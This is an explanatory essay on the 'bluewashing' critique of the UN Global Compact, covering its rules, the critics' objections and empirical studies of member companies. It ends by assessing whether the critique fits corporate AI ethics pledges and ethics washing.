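# Bluewashing: the critique of the UN Global Compact and its use as an analogy for AI ethics pledges

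## What the Global Compact asks of companies, and the charge of bluewashing

A company is bluewashing when it uses an association with the United Nations to improve its reputation without a matching change in its conduct. The word is modelled on "greenwashing", with the blue of the UN flag in place of green. Campaigners used it in 2000 against the UN Global Compact, a voluntary UN programme in which companies declare support for principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Critics of the AI industry now make a similar complaint about companies that publish ethical principles or sign safety pledges, although the philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "ethics bluewashing" in a different sense. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the Compact requires of its members and what its critics alleged.

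### The programme and its rules

Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the Compact to business leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 31 January 1999. *United Nations corporate partnerships* (Fall and Zahran, 2010) reprints part of the speech, in which Annan offered companies a bargain. He asked them to adopt a set of core values. He said they could either press governments to give UN bodies more money and authority or act directly in their own operations. In return, the UN would help them put the values into practice and would make the political case for open markets. Annan warned that the open global market might otherwise come under threat.

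The launch followed in New York on 26 July 2000. Accounts at the time mentioned about fifty companies; the UN Global Compact's *25 years of uniting business for a better future* gives the number as 44. They signed up to nine principles, which the UN drew from existing international declarations. Two ask companies to support human rights and avoid complicity in abuses. Four labour principles cover freedom of association and collective bargaining, forced labour, child labour, and discrimination. Three environmental principles ask for a precautionary approach, initiatives that promote environmental responsibility, and the spread of cleaner technology. In 2004 the UN added a tenth principle, against corruption. The principles are broad, with phrases such as "should support" and "should undertake initiatives", and none sets a level of performance that an outsider could measure.

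When the UN Global Compact announced its strategy for 2026 to 2030, it reported over 23,000 member companies in more than 160 countries. It puts its total membership above 25,000, including universities, business associations, charities and other non-business members.

A company joins the Global Compact by sending a letter from its chief executive to the UN Secretary-General. According to Fall and Zahran (2010), the chief executive pledges to make the Compact's principles part of the company's strategy, daily operations and culture, to advocate the Compact in public, and to publish a yearly account of what the company has done. Publishing this account, called the Communication on Progress, is the only obligation whose breach the Compact's office can establish without an investigation.

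The UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide* gives the current timetable. Companies could file from 1 April to 31 July 2026. Those that had not filed were labelled "non-communicating" on their public profiles from 1 August. They have until 31 December to file late, and on 1 January 2027 the office removes any that still have not filed from the list of members, which the UN calls delisting. Companies file a statement of continued support from the chief executive, plus either a questionnaire or an uploaded sustainability report. The questionnaire covers governance and the four subjects of the principles. The office neither scores nor ranks the answers, according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress Questionnaire*, but it does put nearly all of them online.

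Many members do not meet even this requirement. The UN Global Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* listed 4,707 names after the July deadline, equal to about a fifth of the companies in the programme. Its *Delisted Participants* has 20,671 entries, including non-business members and removals for any reason.

A company can also lose its membership for misconduct. Under the UN Global Compact's *Integrity Measures Policy*, last updated in March 2024, anyone may submit an allegation of "systematic or egregious" abuse of the principles to the Compact's office. The office discards frivolous complaints, sends the others to the company for written comment, and offers to help it fix the problem. A company that refuses to talk for two months may be labelled non-communicating. The office delists a company for the abuse itself only as a last resort, when the company has admitted the abuse or a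 court or similar body has found it guilty. The office also reserves the right to remove a company whose listing harms the Compact's reputation.

### The four flaws

On 20 July 2000, before the Compact's launch, nineteen academics and campaigners, including the heads of Greenpeace International and the Third World Network, wrote to Annan to object. They warned that many corporations would gladly wrap themselves in the UN flag to "bluewash" their image while avoiding significant changes in behaviour (the letter appears in CorpWatch's *Letters to Kofi Annan Blasting the Global Compact Corporations*, 2000). They sent a sharper letter five days later, after seeing which companies were joining. In September the San Francisco campaign group behind the CorpWatch website published *Tangled Up In Blue*, which set out the full case under four headings: wrong companies, wrong relationship, wrong image,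 and no monitoring or enforcement.

"Wrong companies" meant known violators. The members included Nike, Shell, BP, Rio Tinto and Novartis. Nike was then the chief target of the campaign against sweatshops, and the July letter accused it of fighting independent inspection. When the University of Oregon joined a labour-monitoring scheme that unions supported, Nike's chief executive, Phil Knight, withdrew a $30 million donation. Annan's office had issued guidelines on 17 July 2000 that barred companies complicit in human rights abuses from partnership with the UN. The critics held that Shell's record in Nigeria made it such a company, and that Annan had therefore broken the guidelines within days of publishing them. CorpWatch also argued that the UN could not know which companies the guidelines excluded without monitoring them, which UN officials said they could not do.

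CorpWatch objected in principle to the UN partnering with companies. It argued that partners share goals, whereas a company answers to its shareholders and the UN answers to the world's peoples. In its view, the UN could properly buy goods from companies or hold them to account, but it could not regulate a company while also being its partner.

Critics worried that companies would benefit from the UN's image, and they could cite the UN's own words. UN Development Programme guidelines acknowledged that in joint publicity "a mutual image transfer inevitably takes place." Annan's July guidelines allowed companies limited use of the UN name and olive-branch emblem, though not to sell products. CorpWatch imagined Rio Tinto funding a clinic run by the World Health Organization, with the two logos side by side, and featuring it in a television commercial. At the launch, a Nike representative declined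 to answer when asked whether the company's swoosh might one day appear next to the UN emblem. *The United Nations Sits in Suspicious Company*, CorpWatch's article for the *International Herald Tribune*, conceded that nobody would be selling shoes with Annan's endorsement. It warned instead of a glossy advertisement about ending poverty while conditions in Nike's Asian factories stayed much the same.

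The other three complaints depend on the one about monitoring. Companies could declare support for the principles without committing to follow them, and CorpWatch argued that business had insisted on this. Its evidence was a newspaper article by Maria Livanos Cattaui, secretary-general of the International Chamber of Commerce, the main business body behind the Compact. She wrote that companies "would look askance" at any proposal to let campaigners or UN agencies assess their conduct. Pierre Sané, the head of Amnesty International, took part in the launch but asked there for independent monitoring, public reporting of the results, and sanctions for violators.

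CorpWatch wanted a different kind of instrument more than a better Compact. It called for support for binding environmental and health treaties, and for the United States to pay its UN dues without conditions. It also supported a "Citizens Compact", endorsed by over seventy groups, that called for a legal framework for corporate behaviour. Above all, it backed a code of conduct on companies and human rights that might eventually become legally binding. A UN expert body, the Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, was drafting the code.

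The Sub-Commission approved that code in 2003 as a set of "Norms" for transnational corporations, but in 2004 its parent body, the Commission on Human Rights, declared that the text had no legal standing. Annan then appointed John Ruggie, who had defended the Compact as a UN official in 2000, to study the question again. Ruggie set the Norms aside and wrote the non-binding Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011.

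### The case for a forum without police

Ruggie had answered the critics' first letter within a day. In his reply, which CorpWatch published with the letters, he wrote that governments had given the UN neither the mandate nor the capacity to regulate companies. The Compact was therefore "a learning model", not a code of conduct or a means of assessing corporate performance. At least once a year, companies would publicly state what concrete steps they had taken. Unions and civil society groups would bring their expertise to the discussion, and good practice would spread. Critics could judge the companies' statements for themselves, with the same information as everyone else.

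He wrote that voluntary initiatives such as the Compact are "no substitute for effective action by governments", but that people can design them faster and use them alongside other measures. This position is stronger than critics sometimes allowed, because in 2000 there was no binding global code for the Compact to weaken. Without authority from member states, a UN office would probably have been able to inspect very few of the thousands of companies involved.

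The Compact's open admission policy was also deliberate. When Fall and Zahran later proposed entry criteria, officials in the Secretary-General's office replied that screening companies against preset criteria went against the Compact's founding principles, and the Compact's own office said that companies with problems could join if they were willing to change. The United Nations (2011) added, in the Secretary-General's formal comments, that too high a barrier could keep out participants who might contribute a great deal. There is a good argument for this policy, since a programme meant to teach companies better conduct has more to offer those that behave badly than those that already meet its principles. On this view, the presence of Nike and Shell counts in the Compact's favour.

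In his comments, the Secretary-General stressed that members may not use the UN's emblem. They may use only a version of the Compact's separate logo with the words "We support the Global Compact", and only with prior approval. This addresses the fear that companies will put the UN emblem in their advertising. It does less to address the wider worry about image, since a company can still tell the public that it belongs to a UN initiative.

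Ruggie's defence relies heavily on publicity, which the present rules only partly provide. The yearly reports are public, but the integrity policy calls for everyone involved in a complaint about abuse to make no public statements until the matter closes, the company admits the abuse, or a court finds it guilty. This silence may be fair to the company, but it withholds the information outsiders most need to judge the company's conduct.

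### The inspectors' verdict and the reforms

Fall and Zahran reviewed the Compact's first decade, up to April 2010, for the Joint Inspection Unit, the UN's external oversight body. They credited the Compact with making cooperation between the UN and business legitimate and with building a large membership, but concluded that it had been less successful in getting companies to turn their commitment into real policy change. They could not confirm that companies were bluewashing, and they said nobody could measure whether members carried out the principles because no one assessed this independently.

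The inspectors planned to survey business and non-business members, but the Compact's office declined to share contact details, citing confidentiality and "client survey fatigue". They could survey only the Compact's 90 national networks, of which 43 per cent replied. They also read a random sample of 58 self-reports. Two thirds met all the formal requirements, with the environmental principles reported best and those on freedom of association, child labour and forced labour worst. The Compact's website showed some unsatisfactory reports as complete and made the opposite error with others. The office told the inspectors it could not check what companies wrote. Of 73 complaints about abuse, 29 had gone through the dialogue procedure, but the inspectors could not obtain detailed figures on how these had ended.

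The Compact's leadership rejected the report. In a statement released that March (UN Global Compact, 2011), its executive director, Georg Kell, said the inspectors had made egregious errors and had failed to grasp the role business must play in the UN's work. The statement cited surveys of thousands of businesses, which documented good practice in detail, and the expulsion of more than 2,000 companies. Neither point answers the inspectors' main objection. They had already discounted the surveys because companies were assessing themselves, and the companies were expelled for failing to report. The Secretary-General's comments seven months later were much warmer and said many of the recommendations were already being addressed.

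The Global Compact's office has gradually tightened its reporting rules. In 2003 only about 40 per cent of members filed reports. The office introduced reporting guidelines in 2004 and integrity measures in 2005. In 2006 it removed 335 companies that had missed two yearly deadlines in a row, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *335 Companies Delisted as Part of Quality Drive*. The two-year allowance was still in force when the office expelled 657 companies in 2014, as Sustainable Brands reported in *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*. Under the 2024 policy, a company that misses the July deadline has only until the end of December to file.

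The UN Global Compact has also met several of the inspectors' requests. They wanted a reporting template in all six official UN languages, and the questionnaire is now available in all six. They wanted non-business members to report, and these members must now do so every two years. But the Compact has not acted on the inspectors' call to translate its principles into concrete standards, with special mechanisms to monitor compliance. It still states in its policy that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor or measure what members do. The reforms have raised the risk for companies that fail to report, but a company that files on time and behaves badly faces much the same risk as before.

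### Why missing checks might matter

A small model shows what the critics feared. Suppose that a company has joined, and that living up to the principles would cost it an amount C, in higher wages, say, or cleaner plant. It can instead shirk, which means taking the benefits of membership while not meeting its obligations. Outsiders then detect the shirking with probability p, and if they do the company loses L in sales, contracts and good name. The expected cost of shirking is p times L, so shirking pays whenever

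p × L < C.

As an invented example, let C = 5 and L = 20. If p is 0.1, shirking costs the company 2 on average and real change costs 5, so it shirks. If p rises to 0.3, shirking costs 6 on average, so the company does better to change. The switch comes at p = C/L, which is 0.25 here. The company's intentions when it signed make no difference in this model, so it may shirk even if it signed in good faith.

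Checks also affect whether a company joins. Let membership be worth B to a company whether or not it changes. With B = 3 and p = 0.1, a company that joins and shirks gains 1, while one that joins and changes loses 2. Weak checks would thus attract companies that don't intend to change. If p rises to 0.3, both options leave the company worse off, so it stays away. With B = 8 at the same p, it would join and change. Stricter checks can therefore improve members' conduct or shrink the membership, depending on how much the UN's name is worth to the company. The UN's fear of a high barrier is therefore reasonable on the critics' own assumptions.

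Defenders of the learning view would deny that C is a fixed cost that companies already know and choose to avoid. On their account, many companies fall short because they do not know how to trace child labour through a chain of suppliers or write a workable policy on bribery. Advice and examples from other members lower C. If C falls from 5 to 1, the company changes even at p = 0.1 and without any inspection, since 2 is now more than 1. Some changes may even save money, in which case C is negative and the company gains from changing even without the threat of exposure.

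That reply is coherent, but it depends on how much learning lowers C. If C falls from 5 to 3, the company still shirks at p = 0.1. Which account better describes real members is an empirical question, and some statistical studies have since reported that members do shirk.

### Four separate claims

The charge of bluewashing bundles together four claims, and support for one of them does little for the rest.

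One claim is that poor performers join. CorpWatch's list of notorious members shows that some did, but because the critics picked their examples, it cannot show that bad companies were more likely to join than good ones. Testing that would require comparing the earlier records of companies that joined with those of similar companies that did not. Even if the joiners' records were clearly worse, Ruggie could reply that a program meant to help companies learn should expect members with something to learn.

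Another claim is that members gain reputation. Fall and Zahran reported that businesses join mainly to increase trust in the company and to influence public opinion and national legislation. This is evidence about motive, and a company may join hoping for a better reputation and not get one. A proper test would measure how investors, customers or the press treat a company after it joins.

The dispute centres on the claim that members do not change, which is hard to test. A company's conduct may improve after it joins because the whole industry is improving, or stay poor but still be better than it would have been outside. Testing the claim requires comparing what a company did with what it would have done without joining, and unverified self-reports are weak evidence of that.

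Critics also claim that the pledge displaces binding rules. They wrote in their first letter that asking companies to endorse a vague statement "draws attention away" from action to hold them accountable, while Ruggie thought voluntary and legal measures could work side by side. The failure of the Sub-Commission's code is consistent with the critics' claim but is weak evidence for it, because the code might well have failed even if Annan had never spoken at Davos. By CorpWatch's own account, the United States already opposed the Sub-Commission's work in 2000, and the International Chamber of Commerce had welcomed the absence of detailed rules for transnational corporations at the 1992 Earth Summit. Records of officials or lobbyists using the Compact as a reason not to legislate would be better evidence. Studies of member companies cannot settle the question, since a pledge could improve the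 conduct of every company that signs it and still delay a law that would have bound the others.

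## Studies of whether companies changed after joining the Compact

Researchers testing the charge of bluewashing have mostly compared the conduct of Compact members and other companies. Their studies mainly address whether companies change after joining, but also whether poor performers join and whether members use the UN's name to their advantage. None of the studies measures whether the Compact has delayed binding rules.

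Some early results were favourable. According to the summary in Berliner and Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2014), Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell (2010) examined the world's 2,000 largest companies. They found that members were more likely than non-members to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the 100 "most sustainable" corporations.

This comparison is vulnerable to selection bias because companies choose whether to join, and those that do may have been different all along. A company that already has a human rights policy gives up little by joining, so members could look better than non-members even if the Compact had no effect. Members could also look worse, even if the Compact helps them, if companies with bad reputations are the most eager to join. To separate the effect of joining from differences that already existed, researchers need to follow companies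 over time.

### American companies before and after joining

Berliner and Prakash studied 2,950 large, publicly traded US companies from 2000 to 2010. Their data contain 21,738 company-years, each covering one company for one year. Only 42 of the companies had joined the Compact by the end of 2009.

Berliner and Prakash measured conduct using the KLD ratings, in which analysts mark each company every year against a list of "strengths" and "concerns". They used the nine strengths and eleven concerns that deal with the environment and human rights, including labour. The strengths are mostly policies and programmes, such as recycling schemes or a written human rights policy. The concerns are problems in the business itself, such as hazardous waste, substantial emissions or labour abuses in the supply chain. They added up each company's strengths and concerns separately and expressed the totals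 in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely companies' scores spread in a given year.

Their main method, called differences-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-members from the change among members:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before).

In a hypothetical example, members' average number of concerns rises from 1.0 to 1.8 after they join, while non-members' average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 over the same years. The estimated effect of joining is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Members' higher starting point does not affect this estimate, and neither does a trend that all companies share.

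Berliner and Prakash found that joining raised both scores. Strengths went up by 1.45 standard deviations relative to non-members, and concerns by 0.71. In plain counts, a member gained about one extra strength and half an extra concern. They repeated the calculation in several ways:

| Method | Effect on strengths | Effect on concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 1.45 | 0.71 |
| Each member matched with five non-members of similar size and profit | 0.96 | 0.49 |
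| The same matching, but within each sector | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Joining predicted from how many peers had joined | 5.08 | 3.53 |

The last method uses the fact that companies tend to join when others in their sector have joined, at home or abroad. Berliner and Prakash assumed that peers' membership affects a company's conduct only by influencing whether it joins. If so, the method separates the effect of joining from the company's own reasons for joining. But campaigners may also be growing more active in sectors where many companies are joining, which would break the assumption. Effects of 3.5 or 5 standard deviations are also hard to take literally, so the matched estimates are probably a better guide to the size of the effect.

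Berliner and Prakash interpret the pattern as "strategic shirking", in which members take cheap steps that look good and leave the expensive problems alone. This is what one would expect of a programme that cannot detect or punish shirking. The result is therefore relevant mainly to the claim that members do not change.

Future members already had more concerns than other companies, which Berliner and Prakash take as a sign that companies join to repair their reputations. But future members also had more strengths. These raw averages do not account for company size, and analysts probably record more strengths and concerns for bigger companies.

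### How far the American result can be trusted

The sample includes only 42 Compact members, so a few companies with unusual histories could shift the estimates substantially. All 42 are large, publicly listed American companies, and Berliner and Prakash say their findings may not extend to smaller members or other countries.

Berliner and Prakash found that members' concerns rose relative to those of other companies, which is puzzling because a company that joins and shirks should carry on as before. One possible reason is that companies join when they expect trouble, for instance because they are expanding into a dirtier business. The matching does not rule this out, since it pairs companies on sales, profits and sector but not on their earlier ratings.

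Another possible reason is that membership draws attention. A company's public commitment to human rights gives journalists and campaigners a reason to check its conduct, and what they find may be recorded in the ratings as a new concern. Something similar seems to happen when governments force companies to disclose more. Akyildirim, Gozgor and colleagues (2026) studied disclosure mandates that 53 countries introduced at different times. After a mandate, outside monitors detected more misleading statements about social and environmental matters, especially from larger and more visible companies.

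Berliner and Prakash anticipated this objection. In their sample, 83 per cent of companies had no recorded concerns, which could mean either that they had clean records or that nobody had looked closely. They fitted a model that jointly estimates the chance that a company received too little scrutiny and the number of concerns once scrutiny was adequate. Members got more attention than non-members for their strengths. Attention to concerns did not differ significantly between the two groups, and members still had more concerns.

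This check helps, but it is weaker than the main analysis. The model was too complex to compare each company with its own past, and its estimate for concerns is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. It also treats scrutiny as either adequate or not, so it could miss analysts looking harder at companies they were already watching. The breakdown by subject gives some further reason for doubt. Human rights concerns rose by 1.02 standard deviations, but the labour part of that score depends on "major recent controversies", which is close to a measure of publicity. Environmental concerns rose by 0.46 standard deviations, and extra publicity is a less natural explanation for that rise because several of those concerns track what a company emits or makes.

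The view that strengths are superficial is fairly well supported for the environment. A company can score for a recycling programme that achieves little, and the "clean energy" strength can include merely acknowledging the effects of climate change on the business. Berliner and Prakash also cite Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), who compared the environmental ratings with pollution records. Concerns were associated with higher past and future pollution, but strengths had no such association with actual performance. The view is weaker for labour, where a company can earn a strength for particularly good union relations abroad, which are neither cheap nor cosmetic.

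Berliner and Prakash call the Compact's design inadequate and its performance disappointing, but they do not call it bluewashing. They recommend treating it as a first attempt on which the UN could build something stricter. They welcome the tighter reporting deadlines but warn that monitoring costs money and that a demanding programme may attract few members. This is a sensible reading of their evidence, which gives stronger support to the claim that large American members did not fix costly problems than to the claim that joining made them worse.

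### Private and listed companies

A larger study suggests that the American result depends partly on who owns the company. *Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (Li and Wu, 2020) covered companies around the world from 2007 to 2015, including private ones, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Li and Wu counted harmful incidents instead of using analysts' ratings, drawing on a database that the firm RepRisk compiled from media reports and other documents. Private companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, but listed companies did not. Listed companies were also more likely to show decoupling, a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does.

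*Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility* (Kosdrosky, 2017), a University of Michigan account of an earlier version of the study, gives the sample as 6,420 companies that joined between 2007 and 2016. Private companies reduced their negative impacts by "6.3 percent per month". This presumably means that the monthly level was 6.3 per cent lower, since a 6.3 per cent fall every month would more than halve the incidents within a year. Listed companies showed no change overall, and in some cases a slight increase.

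Li and Wu attribute the difference to a conflict between shareholders and everyone else. Better wages or cleaner materials cost money now, and the benefits go largely to outsiders or arrive years later. Li gave Kosdrosky the example of Patagonia, the clothing company, whose chief executive can decide to buy organic cotton and accept a lower margin. The head of a listed company has to justify the same decision to shareholders. Listed companies with well-known consumer brands did better. They have more to lose if they are caught shirking, because consumers can punish them directly.

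That exception supports the explanation, because it would not be expected if private and listed companies simply differed in character. Li and Wu also tested whether selective entry into the Compact or differences in media exposure could explain the pattern, and concluded that they could not. Greater scrutiny after joining is unlikely to explain the improvement among private companies, because it would have raised the number of recorded incidents.

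Li and Wu's finding for listed companies agrees with Berliner and Prakash's but is milder. Listed companies failed to improve after joining, but there was little sign that they got worse. Li and Wu's finding for private companies contradicts the claim that members do not change. A blanket charge of bluewashing therefore goes too far, though it may fit many of the famous companies that campaigners had in mind in 2000.

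### Answering complaints in the UN's name

Ratings and incident counts may miss smaller changes in how members behave. Thrall (2021), in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*, argues that earlier researchers measured things that were either too easy or too hard for companies to achieve. Any company can write a policy, but even a committed one may struggle to change conditions at thousands of suppliers within a few years. That difficulty could explain why members' concerns did not fall, but not why they rose.

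Thrall studied whether companies publicly answer accusations against them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-governmental organisation, collects complaints from unions, campaigners and local groups, asks the company to respond, and publishes the reply or notes that there was none. The sample contains 1,515 of these requests, made between 2004 and 2018 to companies among the world's 2,000 largest listed firms. Most of the complaints were little known, so a company could have kept quiet in the hope that nobody would notice.

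Non-members answered about 67 per cent of the requests and members about 88 per cent. After adjusting for year, company size, earlier complaints and fixed differences between companies, Thrall estimated the gap at 14.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 5.2 to 24.0. To check whether members had simply faced complaints that were easier to answer, Thrall compared members and non-members accused in the same complaint, using 81 complaints that each named at least four companies. Members were again more likely to respond, by about 23 points, but this comparison could not adjust for fixed differences between companies and so probably overstates the gap. Thrall does not treat the 14.6-point estimate as proof of cause and effect.

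The proposed explanation is that association with the UN makes it safer for a company to answer accusations. A public reply draws attention to the accusation, but a member can present the problem as a lapse by a responsible company. The shipping company Maersk ignored a request in 2007, before it joined. In 2010, a year after joining, it answered a complaint that a contractor's workers had assaulted union dockworkers in Mumbai, and closed its reply by mentioning its Compact membership. The security company G4S had always replied, but its replies changed after it joined. When it answered a complaint in 2012 about its work in the occupied West Bank, it reprinted an entire article from the Danish UN Association that praised the company for joining.

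The higher response rate is only partial evidence against bluewashing, though Thrall sees it as the opposite of what bluewashing would produce. Answering a complaint in public is a real change in conduct, and it can lead to further changes. In 2005 the jeweller Tiffany replied to a complaint by defending its imports of Burmese gems, came under pressure from campaigners, and stopped the imports two days later. But Thrall has no systematic data on whether companies fixed the problems they wrote about, and the count of responses includes flat denials. The Maersk and G4S letters show companies using the UN's name to try to protect their reputations, much as CorpWatch predicted. These letters are some of the most direct evidence on the claim about reputation, but they don't show whether readers were persuaded.

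Ruggie, who defended the Compact, expected members to improve by learning from each other, which should take years. Thrall argues that a company can use the UN's name from its first day of membership, and Maersk had been a member for barely a year when it replied. If Thrall is right about the mechanism, the Compact changed this behaviour by letting companies benefit from its reputation, and the learning forum contributed little.

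### Whether fear of scrutiny keeps bad companies out

The claim that poor performers join the Compact assumes that joining is safe for them. Kayser, Maxwell and Toffel questioned this assumption in a study that went through several versions. The earliest, *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs a Clearer Signal* (Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell, 2013), argued that a programme without inspectors can still deter companies from joining. Campaigners can use the public list of members to look for hypocrites, and sincere members have reason to help them because hypocrites devalue the membership. A company that has already published misleading information about itself would therefore risk exposure by joining.

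The next version, *Supply chain screening without certification* (Kayser, Maxwell and Toffel, 2014), tested the idea on 2,043 companies in 42 countries. Companies with misleading disclosures were less likely to join, and this effect was stronger for smaller companies and in countries with more activist pressure and stronger norms of openness. The activist result is the least secure because it had not held up in the 2013 draft. A later revision, *Signaling without Certification* (Kayser, Maxwell and Toffel, 2014, revised 2016), extended the sample to nearly 2,600 companies in 44 countries and again found that scrutiny discouraged weaker companies from joining.

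This evidence is compatible with Berliner and Prakash's finding that future members had more concerns than other companies, because misleading disclosure is different from bad conduct. The theory gives no reason why a company that pollutes heavily but reports it candidly would stay out of the Compact. Kayser and colleagues also expected the deterrent to be weak for prominent companies, which campaigners watch whether or not they join. Berliner and Prakash's sample consists of large American companies, for which the deterrent should matter least. The same reasoning slightly weakens the objection that membership inflated those companies' recorded concerns, since joining would have added little to the attention they already received.

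Research outside the Compact gives some support to the idea that public pressure discourages greenwashing. *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (Work in Progress, 2016) reports that companies with poor environmental records were especially unlikely to greenwash in countries with many environmental groups. *Environmental policy and stakeholder engagement* (Keresztúri, 2024) reports that about 7 per cent of large companies in 23 developed economies improved their environmental score while causing severe environmental damage at least once in 13 years. Such companies were less common where the public was more environmentally aware. *MNEs' CSR Decoupling* (He and Li) applies the same reasoning to multinationals that have already joined the Compact, arguing that pressure in the countries where they operate should narrow the gap between commitment and conduct.

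### What outside audits changed in the chemical industry

If weak monitoring explains the disappointing results for listed companies, adding monitoring should improve them. The Compact has never tried this, but the chemical industry has, in its voluntary programme Responsible Care. The programme began with a design much like the Compact's. Companies could join regardless of their record, the programme published their names, and members had to report on their progress each year.

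The early results were poor. Kayser and colleagues summarise several studies, including one by King and Lenox (2000), which found that members polluted more than non-members and improved more slowly. Companies in the industry knew one another and, as Berliner and Prakash note, faced considerable peer pressure to comply, so the finding counts against the view that shared norms can replace inspection.

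In 2005 Responsible Care brought in outside auditors. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), as described by Berliner and Prakash, found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. This reversal is the best available evidence that a programme's design affects its members' conduct, because the industry and the programme stayed the same while the rules changed. But it was not an experiment. The audits might have improved the average partly by driving out the worst polluters, and other pressures on chemical companies may have changed at about the same time.

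Results from outside the Compact suggest that audits help but don't guarantee success. Berliner and Prakash cite two studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that requires outside audits. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified American plants complied better with the Clean Air Act, while a British study from 2003 found no improvement in plants' compliance with regulations.

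Responsible Care's solution would also be difficult to copy in practice. An auditor can visit a chemical plant, but the Compact's principles extend to a member's suppliers. According to Thrall, Compact member Ford reported buying from more than 4,400 sites in over sixty countries, with another 10,000 indirect suppliers. Only 13 per cent of initiatives that bring together companies and public bodies have any capacity to monitor, and 8 per cent can enforce their rules. Thrall also cites research showing that auditors report fewer violations when the factory's owner hires them.

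## How far the critique fits corporate AI principles

Writers on AI ethics also use the word "bluewashing", but with another meaning. Floridi's *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (2019) defines "ethics bluewashing" as making misleading claims, or taking superficial measures, to look more digitally ethical than one is. Floridi meant it as the digital version of greenwashing. No colour stood for good conduct in digital technology, so he chose blue to distinguish the
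term from its environmental counterpart. In a footnote, he mentioned the older use of the word against the UN Global Compact and set it aside.

Bluewashing in Floridi's sense doesn't have to involve the UN or any other public body. A company can do it through advertising, or by setting up an advisory group that has no power or is too uncritical. Floridi had himself been a member of an AI advisory council that Google closed in 2019. His separate term "ethics lobbying" means using digital ethics to delay, weaken, replace or avoid good and necessary legislation. Ethics bluewashing thus covers companies that seek a better reputation without changing their conduct, while ethics lobbying covers pledges that displace binding rules. CorpWatch had treated these as one complaint in 2000.

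Floridi wrote only that companies are "at least suspected" of ethics lobbying, and he did not document a case in which it succeeded. He also defended self-regulation where the law is absent, needs interpreting, or permits something a company still ought not to do. Ruggie made a similar argument for the Compact.

The more common term is "ethics washing". Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credited it to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner's main worry was that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the company receiving 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

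The accusation of ethics washing can also go too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned that critics had begun to dismiss moral philosophy itself as a cover for bad behaviour. The term later became familiar enough that Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, assumed most people knew it.

Neither Floridi nor Wagner drew on the research about Compact members, and that research was not about AI. Comparing the two kinds of pledge therefore means combining two separate bodies of work.

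### Testing the analogy

An argument from analogy applies a conclusion about a familiar case to a less familiar one. To test it, one identifies what causes the result in the first case, checks whether the same causes are present in the second, and asks whether any difference between the cases would change the result. Many differences would not, such as the fact that Nike makes shoes and OpenAI makes software.

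The model of shirking at the Compact was based on the chance of detection (p), the loss if caught (L) and the cost of real change (C). A difference between the Compact and AI principles matters if it changes one of them. For AI, p seems lower because the systems are opaque, they change quickly, and few outsiders watch the companies.

The opacity remains in 2026. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) found that 97.3 per cent of 2,972 companies in eleven sectors gave no public evidence of keeping a formal register of their AI models. Outsiders often cannot tell which systems a company runs or how well they work. But a public AI product is easier to examine in some ways than an older industry's supply chain. Anyone can question a public chatbot and publish the answers, whereas campaigners in 2000 could not walk into a Nike supplier's factory. Training data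 and internal uses of AI are much harder to check than a product's public behaviour.

Rapid change also remains a problem. A factory can return to bad practices after an inspection, but a software company can change its product for every customer in a day, so a test result describes one version of a system and soon goes out of date.

The shortage of watchdogs has eased considerably. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation that ranks companies, coordinates a coalition of investors and civil society groups that presses technology companies on AI ethics. According to its *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), dozens of new contributors have joined since 2022. Governments and research groups have also begun checking what AI developers do about safety. But many of these watchdogs depend on what companies choose to publish, so the chance of detection has probably risen by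 less than the number of watchdogs. The World Benchmarking Alliance found that even companies claiming to assess their effects on human rights rarely disclosed which groups or AI functions they had examined, or what they had found.

The law has also changed since Floridi wrote, when there was almost no AI-specific legislation. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and is applying it in stages, California has passed a transparency law for the most advanced models, and South Korea began enforcing its AI Basic Act in 2026. Where such laws apply, a company that ignores its principles may also face a fine, which raises L.

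### What a sponsor adds

The table compares the Compact with the principles a company writes for itself. The last column adds the nearest AI equivalent of the Compact, a letter that eight companies and industry bodies signed in February 2024 with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

| Feature | UN Global Compact | A company's own AI principles | UNESCO letter |
|---|---|---|---|
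| Sponsor | The UN | None | UNESCO |
| Entry requirement | A letter from the chief executive | None; the company publishes a text | Signature |
| Precision | Ten broad principles, the same for every member | The company chooses the wording and can change it | Broad values, plus duties to test systems and deal with harm |
| Reporting | Yearly and public | At the company's discretion | None announced |
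| Outside checks | None on the content of reports | None unless the company invites them | None announced |
| Sanction | Removal from the list, mainly for not reporting | None beyond bad publicity | None announced |
| Relation to law | Voluntary; no binding global code in 2000 | Voluntary, beside a growing body of AI law | Voluntary; defers to domestic law on remedies |

The first row matters most. A company that writes its own principles does not borrow a public body's name, so it cannot be bluewashing in the original sense. If its principles are empty, the right charge is ethics washing. The company has to supply its own credibility, and CorpWatch's complaint about the UN's image does not apply.

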